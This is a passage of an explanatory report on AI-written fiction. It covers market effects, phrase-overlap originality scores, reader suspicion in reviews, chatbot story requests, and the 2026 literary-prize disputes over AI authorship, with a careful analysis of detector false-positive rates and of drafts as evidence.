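Pangram's false alarms should barely affect the bottom row. If a human novel has 250 passages and each has a 0.04% chance of being falsely flagged, the book has about a 10% chance of landing in the middle row and almost no chance of reaching 25%. Missed AI text is a bigger concern, because in the MFA experiment Pangram missed nearly all the text by models trained on one author's books. A novel written that way would probably count as human here, and it might well be among the better sellers.

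### Whether AI books take sales from human ones

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that AI books dilute the market, so that each book earns less because more books compete for the same readers. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of released books in their data grew 38-fold, while quarterly revenue grew only 9-fold. These figures exaggerate the change because the data contain only books released since January 2023 and the count is cumulative. Publishing at a constant rate would have produced a 13-fold rise over those 13 quarters. Books also tend to sell less as they age, which would lower the average revenue per book even if nothing else changed.

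Comparing revenue in the first 90 days avoids both problems. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, average revenue for novels with no detected AI text fell in seven of eight genre groups. It rose by 35% in the eighth, fantasy and horror, where AI text appeared latest and least. This pattern is consistent with dilution, but growing demand for fantasy novels would produce it too. With only eight groups and no experiment, the data can't rule that out.

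Reimers and Waldfogel found little sign of harm to human authors. The number of human-written books and their ratings held steady, and authors active before ChatGPT published more from 2024 on. Both studies can be right if authors are publishing more books and earning less from each. Readers of self-published genre fiction may also switch between similar books more easily than other readers.

This dispute matters in American copyright law. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a 2025 case about training AI on authors' books, the judge wrote that market dilution could decide such cases but that the authors had offered no evidence of it.

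### Rare phrases and originality

To find out what the successful AI novels have in common, Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for rare phrases that also appear in other books. A phrase counted if it had at least five words, appeared in no more than five volumes in Google Books, and did not appear in a web collection of 4.7 trillion tokens. One example from an AI novel is "The question circled his mind like a vulture". A book's score is the share of its words that are part of such a phrase.

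The 200 highest-earning AI novels averaged 41.6%, and the 200 highest-earning novels with no detected AI text averaged 37.2%. Among the top 50 of each kind, the averages were 45.0% and 37.7%. Fiction that had won or been nominated for major literary prizes averaged 19.1%. The difference between human prize fiction and human genre fiction is about four times the difference between human and AI genre fiction, so the choice of human baseline matters more than whether a person or an AI wrote the book.

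Among the AI best sellers, the overlap score rose by 7.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in revenue. Among the human ones, it rose by 1.1 points, which could be chance. The difference between those two slopes was only borderline significant (p = 0.063). More successful books might also overlap more for another reason, such as following a popular genre's conventions closely. These results therefore don't establish that AI novels succeed by borrowing.

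The test suggests that the best-selling AI novels are less original in their wording than human ones, though the top human novels in the same genres also reuse many phrases. A high score doesn't show that a book copied any particular source. Some of the matching books could also be AI-written, and share phrases with it because similar models wrote both. The test ignores phrases that are common online, so a low score doesn't prove originality either. Prize-winning books, for example, may score low partly because people quote them online.

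### Reviews that accuse a book of being AI

Reviewers have at least started the book, and some say that AI wrote it. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examined 863 reviews of one to three stars for 78 Amazon best sellers, mostly non-fiction. In 38 of them (4.4%), the reviewer suspected that AI wrote the book. The rate was 35.1% for books about generative AI and under 6% in each of the other seven categories, which included gardening and American history. All 13 such reviews of books about generative AI were for three titles.

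A book's subject seems to affect whether readers blame AI for its faults. Among reviews that complained strongly of shallow content, 13.0% also blamed AI when the book was about AI or machine learning, compared with 4.4% when it was about a non-technical subject. Some of that difference may be justified, since people who write about chatbots may be more likely to use them. In seven of the 36 classifiable accusations, reviewers gave no evidence. In others, they pointed to things anyone could check, such as an author who didn't seem to exist or a colouring-book character with leaves growing out of its head.

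Suspicion of AI authorship didn't visibly hurt a book's best-seller rank. The median rank was 5.5 for books with at least one review that raised it and 7.0 for the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. But the study included only best sellers, so it would have missed any book that suspicion had pushed off the list. The most accused book, a guide to making money with ChatGPT, had 4.1 stars from 4,603 reviews, although half of its most prominent critical reviews said AI had written it.

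Low rates of suspicion in reviews don't mean that readers were fooled, because most people never write a review and someone who recognises AI text may not mind it. None of the novels in the study by Chakrabarty and colleagues disclosed whether it contained AI text. Amazon requires authors to report AI-generated text to the company but doesn't pass the information on to customers. A sale therefore shows only that someone wanted the book as advertised. To find out whether buyers recognised AI text, researchers would have to ask them after they had read the book.

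An AI novel that sells as well as a human one may not be as good, because a book can outsell a better one by being cheaper, having a more attractive cover or coming out in the right month. Amazon could learn more than outside researchers by showing an AI label to a random half of the visitors to a book's page and comparing purchases. It could also check how far subscribers read and whether they chose the same author again. How far they read would be better evidence of the writing's quality than the first sale.

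### Stories that people request for themselves

Readers who ask a chatbot for a story know that AI wrote it. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) studied 573,453 English-language conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from April 2023 to May 2024. The users had agreed to let researchers publish their chats in return for free access. Requests for fiction, broadly defined, made up 34% of the conversations, but 2% of the fiction users produced more than 80% of those requests. When only one conversation per user is counted, fiction's share falls to 7.1%.

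About half of the fiction was fan fiction, and over a quarter was sexually explicit. Many users repeatedly asked for nearly the same story. One requested dozens of versions of a story about a news editor who travels back to 1994 to stop her parents' forced marriage, changing details such as whether her scarf was magical. Among the 2% of users with the most fiction conversations, 69% of the opening requests were repeats or near-repeats.

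Gupta and colleagues argue that predictability can be part of the pleasure in such genres. If so, readers sometimes want the sameness that researchers count against AI stories. The users also gave the models more to work with than many experiments do, with a median opening request of 103 words. But the logs don't show whether people enjoyed the results, and someone may ask for a story 30 times because the earlier versions were disappointing. The free service, hosted on a site for AI developers, probably also attracted unusual users, including some who wanted material that other chatbots refuse to write.

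Some readers want both human-written and AI-written stories. Gupta and colleagues describe a fan-fiction writer who had published a chapter every two weeks for years. She discovered that a devoted reader was pasting each chapter into ChatGPT to get a version of the next one while waiting for hers.

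## Disputed authorship in literary prizes and publishing

Researchers counting AI-generated pages can estimate how often their detector is wrong and correct the total, but that correction can't tell a prize jury whether one suspect story was written by AI. In 2026 several prizes and publishers had to decide whether a particular author had used AI, and they reached different conclusions from similar kinds of evidence.

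### The Caine Prize

The Caine Prize awards £10,000 a year for a short story by an African writer. In October 2026 the judges chose "The Blue Fighter" by Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza. Days later the journalist Vauhini Vara suggested in The Atlantic that AI had written it. Mutsaka (2026) reports in *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* that the AI detector Pangram attributed the entire story to AI, apart from an excerpt from another author's poem.

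Vara had also tested the earlier winners and a 2021 story by Kundizeza, and Pangram rated them all as human. According to the BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026), she thought the 2021 story was so different in tone from "The Blue Fighter" that two people might have written them. She also noticed many metaphors in "The Blue Fighter" and constructions like "Not with anger, but with the quiet resignation", which she considers typical of AI.

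Kundizeza denies using AI. He said the idea came from a poem by the South African writer Vangile Gantsho about her father's fish tanks, which he combined with memories of his own father, an accountant who gave up his job to grow tomatoes. He also said a writer can change styles, or improve, in five years.

Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the prize's trustees, told Vara that she wanted "proof that does not come from a machine". Literary Hub's *Is It or Isn’t It?* (2026) also quotes her as saying that she would start by believing a writer who said he was telling the truth, especially as the accusers weren't African. She told the BBC that she accepted using a detector as part of a check, but not as the final arbiter.

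The prize then spent a month on a review. Its staff interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and The Shallow Tales Review, which had first published the story in 2025. An outside forensic investigator analysed the metadata of his files, such as when they were created and saved. In its statement of 11 November, the Caine Prize reported four Word drafts, up to 27 hours of writing and editing between April and June 2025, and no evidence of generative AI. The award stands, and the trustees consider the matter closed.

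The Atlantic defended its article in NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), saying that raising the possibility of AI use is in the public interest when one of the most accurate detectors rates a winner as almost 100% AI and all 25 previous winners as human. Kundizeza told NPR that some people still believe the Pangram score.

### Other disputes in 2026

The Commonwealth Short Story Prize had faced a similar dispute over Jamir Nazir's "The Serpent in the Grove". Nazir denies using AI. The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, questioned all five regional winners about how they worked and examined their drafts, time-stamped files and notes. On 22 June its director-general, Farook, announced that the Foundation was satisfied that AI had not written any of the winning stories (*2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update*, 2026).

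The Foundation didn't run a detector. The prize is for unpublished fiction, and Farook (2026), in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, argued in May that running such work through an AI checker raises problems of consent and ownership. Other people could test the stories once the literary magazine Granta published them. Pangram's *AI Is Writing Prize-Winning Fiction* reports strong signs of AI use in three of the five 2026 winners and one of the five from 2025. The Foundation's finding contradicts this for the three 2026 winners. The Foundation later named Nazir the overall winner from 7,806 entries, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026). Granta ended its partnership with the prize.

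The Académie Goncourt, which awards France's best-known literary prize, decided the other way. On 2 September it put Thélyson Orélien's novel *C'était ça ou mourir* on its first list of 16 books. An anonymous account on X accused Orélien of having AI write nearly all of it, and a Pangram analysis followed. According to *Thélyson Orélien Withdrawn from Prix Goncourt 2026 First Selection Over AI Controversy* (Murua, 2026), the Académie removed the book on 25 September. *Le Goncourt retire « C’était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (Yaktu, 2026, in French) reports that the Académie said the novel was "in all likelihood" very largely the product of AI. Orélien rejects the accusations, and his Canadian publisher suspended its promotion of the book.

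In October the Académie's president, Philippe Claudel, defended the decision in RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026), saying that everything pointed the same way whichever detector was used. He also cited findings of plagiarism, which Orélien disputes as well. Plagiarism is a separate charge and easier to check, since anyone can compare the two passages.

Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* after allegations of AI use. Its author said she hadn't used AI herself, but someone she had hired to edit an earlier, self-published version had. *Wild Horse Country* has also faced an allegation of AI use, which its author denies, pointing to drafts and notes.

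"Using AI" can mean very different things. Brittle Paper's *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner After AI Review* (2026) links to a report that Philippe Jaenada, who won the Goncourt in November, admitted using AI a day later, which led to complaints of double standards. Whether the two Goncourt cases are comparable depends on whether he used it for something like looking up a train timetable or for something like generating a chapter. Japan's Hoshi award allows AI, and Yu's *Award-Winning AI Literature* describes one 2026 winner who apparently used it only to name a fictional disease and another who rewrote material that ChatGPT had produced. The organisers counted both as AI-assisted.

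### What a flag is worth

The probability that AI wrote a flagged story depends on the detector's error rates and on the base rate, the share of tested texts that AI wrote.

Suppose a prize runs 7,800 entries through a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If AI wrote 5% of the entries, there are 390 AI stories, and the detector flags 351 of them. It also flags 74 of the 7,410 human stories, so 83% of the 425 flagged stories are by AI. If AI wrote only 1% of the entries, the detector flags 70 AI stories and 77 human ones, and the chance that a flagged story is by AI drops to 48%. Disqualifying every flagged entry would then punish 77 honest writers.

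Prize organisers rarely know what share of their entries were partly created with AI. An exception is the Hoshi award, whose organisers counted 491 of 2,107 entries (23%), according to Yu. A prize that forbids AI presumably receives fewer such entries, but it has no reliable way to count them.

The false-positive rate matters just as much, and 1% is a harsh assumption for Pangram. In one test it wrongly flagged 0.08% of human texts. With the sensitivity still at 90%, the chance that a flagged text is by AI would be:

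| Share of entries by AI | False-positive rate 0.08% | False-positive rate 1% | False-positive rate 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 48% | 23% |
| 5% | 98% | 83% | 61% |
| 23% | 99.7% | 96% | 90% |

Pangram's false-positive rate for prize-winning African or Caribbean fiction could differ from its rate for other texts. The earlier winners are the most direct check, because most of them wrote before ChatGPT existed. Pangram classified all 25 previous Caine winners as human, but a detector that wrongly flagged 3% of such stories would still clear all 25 nearly half the time. Scroll.in also quotes a Pangram researcher as saying that no winning Commonwealth story from before 2025 appeared to be by AI, which adds another 65 stories at five winners a year since 2012. A detector with a 3% error rate would have only a 6% chance of clearing all 90, so the true rate is probably below 3%. But a detector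 with a 1% error rate would clear all 90 about 40% of the time, so we can't determine from these results whether the middle column or the left one applies.

The table also assumes that someone tests every entry. In practice, journalists and readers test the winners of many prizes and write about those that a detector flags. If they checked 100 human-written winners with a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of human-written texts, there would be a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, and the news would cover only the false alarms.

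Claudel's point about several detectors agreeing holds only if they make different mistakes. The flagged story had a 48% chance of being by AI. If it were also flagged by a second detector with the same error rates, whose mistakes were unrelated to the first's, the chance would rise to 99%. If both detectors misread the same habits of style, the second result would add almost no evidence.

Pangram's percentage is the share of a text's segments that it classifies as AI, not the probability that AI wrote the text. *The Part About the Machines* (Tipismana Urbano, 2026) recounts an El País report that a prize-winning Peruvian novel was 99% AI-generated according to Pangram. That score means the detector flagged nearly every segment, not that there was a 1% chance that a person wrote the book. If a writer's style causes the detector to misclassify one page, it will probably misclassify the next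 page too.

### Drafts, earlier work and close reading

Drafts are valuable because they provide evidence that doesn't depend on the detector. They are stronger evidence if someone who had used AI would find it hard to produce the same files. Suppose that eight in ten writers who hadn't used AI could show a set of dated drafts, and that two in ten who had used it could do so. Drafts would then cut the odds of AI authorship to a quarter of what they were, and the chance that a flagged story was by AI would fall from 83% to 54%. If only one in fifty writers who had used AI could produce such files, the chance would fall to 11%. Nobody has measured these rates, so reviewers have to judge them from the files.

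A Word file's metadata can show that a document was open for 27 hours, but the writer could have spent part of that time copying from another window. Some online editors record every insertion and deletion. Such a record is harder to fake, because people usually abandon sentences and move paragraphs as they write. The Caine Prize reported the number of drafts and how long the work took, but not how the wording changed between drafts. Kundizeza's correspondence with the poet is good evidence of where the idea came from, but weaker evidence of who wrote the sentences.

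A lack of drafts proves little, since many writers save over the same file. Drafts can also help an honest author when someone else used AI on the book, as *Shy Girl*'s author says happened to hers. Comparing her manuscript with the version her editor returned could show whether the AI wording was added during editing.

An author's earlier work is useful mainly for testing the detector. Pangram's verdict on the 2021 story suggests that it doesn't simply mistake Kundizeza's English for a chatbot's. The verdict is much weaker evidence of who wrote "The Blue Fighter", because a writer's style can change. Colando and colleagues found that students who had presumably been using chatbots moved towards AI style even in their own reports, and a writer can pick up a phrase like "not with anger, but with" by reading it often. A fairer comparison would use several stories that the author wrote at about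 the same time as the disputed one, in front of witnesses if necessary.

Close reading is weakest as evidence when a critic already suspects AI. Experienced AI users do recognise patterns like the one Vara quoted, but those in the tests by Russell and colleagues read each article without first seeing a verdict. A critic who starts from a Pangram result will find examples to fit it, and many human writers could have written a single contrast or shown a fondness for metaphor. Friday Things' *The Problem With the Latest AI Literary Scandal Isn’t Actually the AI* argues that critics of Nazir's story often confused real AI habits with phrases they simply didn't know.

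People also cite evidence unrelated to the text. Global Voices quotes Hosein, a judge for a Caribbean literary festival, who argued that Nazir had admitted using AI to modify his publicity photograph and so might have used it in his writing too. But many people who would never let a chatbot write their fiction would use software to improve their photograph.

### Writers whose English differs

Mutsaka quotes Kundizeza as saying that AI is biased against "natives who seek to write about their own experiences". The best-known evidence for such bias, the 2023 test of seven detectors on non-native speakers' exam essays, predates Pangram. In a recent paper cited by Vara, researchers at the Free University of Brussels found no case in which Pangram or two other detectors wrongly flagged non-native speakers' English as AI-generated. NPR reports similar findings in most studies of Pangram.

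Those results make it less likely that Pangram flagged "The Blue Fighter" because of a general weakness with non-native English. They don't settle the matter for fiction by African writers, because a test on language learners doesn't cover the many African and Caribbean authors who have spoken English all their lives, in varieties that differ from American and British English. Kejera's *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (2026) discusses another complaint, that prize stories from these regions follow a postcolonial formula. If they do, a person writing for the prize and a model imitating its winners could produce similar stories. The clean results for earlier winners suggest that the formula alone doesn't trigger Pangram, though it could still have some effect.

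A detector with the same error rate for every group can still lead to unfair accusations if people use it on some groups more than others. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 writers, none of whom used AI, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the writers tested. If critics test 500 writers from one group and 50 from the other, they will falsely accuse about five people in the first group and perhaps one, or nobody, in the second. NPR notes that all the writers accused in the year's prize scandals were nonwhite. That could partly reflect which prizes drew attention, since only African writers can win the Caine Prize. Wakatama has no doubt that racism is involved. To find out, researchers could run the winners of many prizes through the same detector, publish all the results, including those classified as human, and see whose work had gone unchecked.

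The harm done by a false accusation also varies. The Commonwealth prize is free to enter, and Farook pointed out that many finalists are at the start of their careers. The Brussels researchers recommend treating a detector's result as an initial reason to investigate further. Wakatama complained that The Atlantic contacted her on a Friday and published on the Sunday, before anyone could look at a draft. From 2027 the Caine Prize will require AI declarations, give its judges guidance and publish its process for handling concerns.

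### How suspicion changes the reading

The juries read for quality and did not set out to test whether they could recognise AI. They praised the stories they chose. According to UnHerd, the Commonwealth judge Sharma Taylor called Nazir's prose "sublime", while UnHerd's critic mocked the same story for lines such as "She had the kind of walking that made benches become men." Louise Doughty, who chaired the judges, still called the story original and deeply moving after the accusations. The Caine judges thought "The Blue Fighter" was the best story of the year, but Vara called it "bad--maudlin and full of tired tropes", as allAfrica's *Zimbabwe* (2026) reports.

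These disagreements can't show that AI stories fool juries, because the reviews of both prizes concluded that people wrote the winners. They also can't show that the critics have better taste, because the critics knew about the accusation when they read the stories, and an AI label lowers readers' ratings even of human stories. Some critics may still have disliked the writing for reasons unrelated to the label, such as an odd metaphor about benches turning into men.

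It would take an experiment to tell whether critics disliked the prose of "The Blue Fighter" itself or were influenced by the suspicion of AI use. Researchers could give the story and several earlier winners to readers who hadn't heard of the dispute, and tell a random half that someone had accused each author of using AI. If only the readers told of the accusation found the prose maudlin, the accusation would explain their reaction. If both groups did, the dispute would be an ordinary disagreement between critics and the jury about the story.
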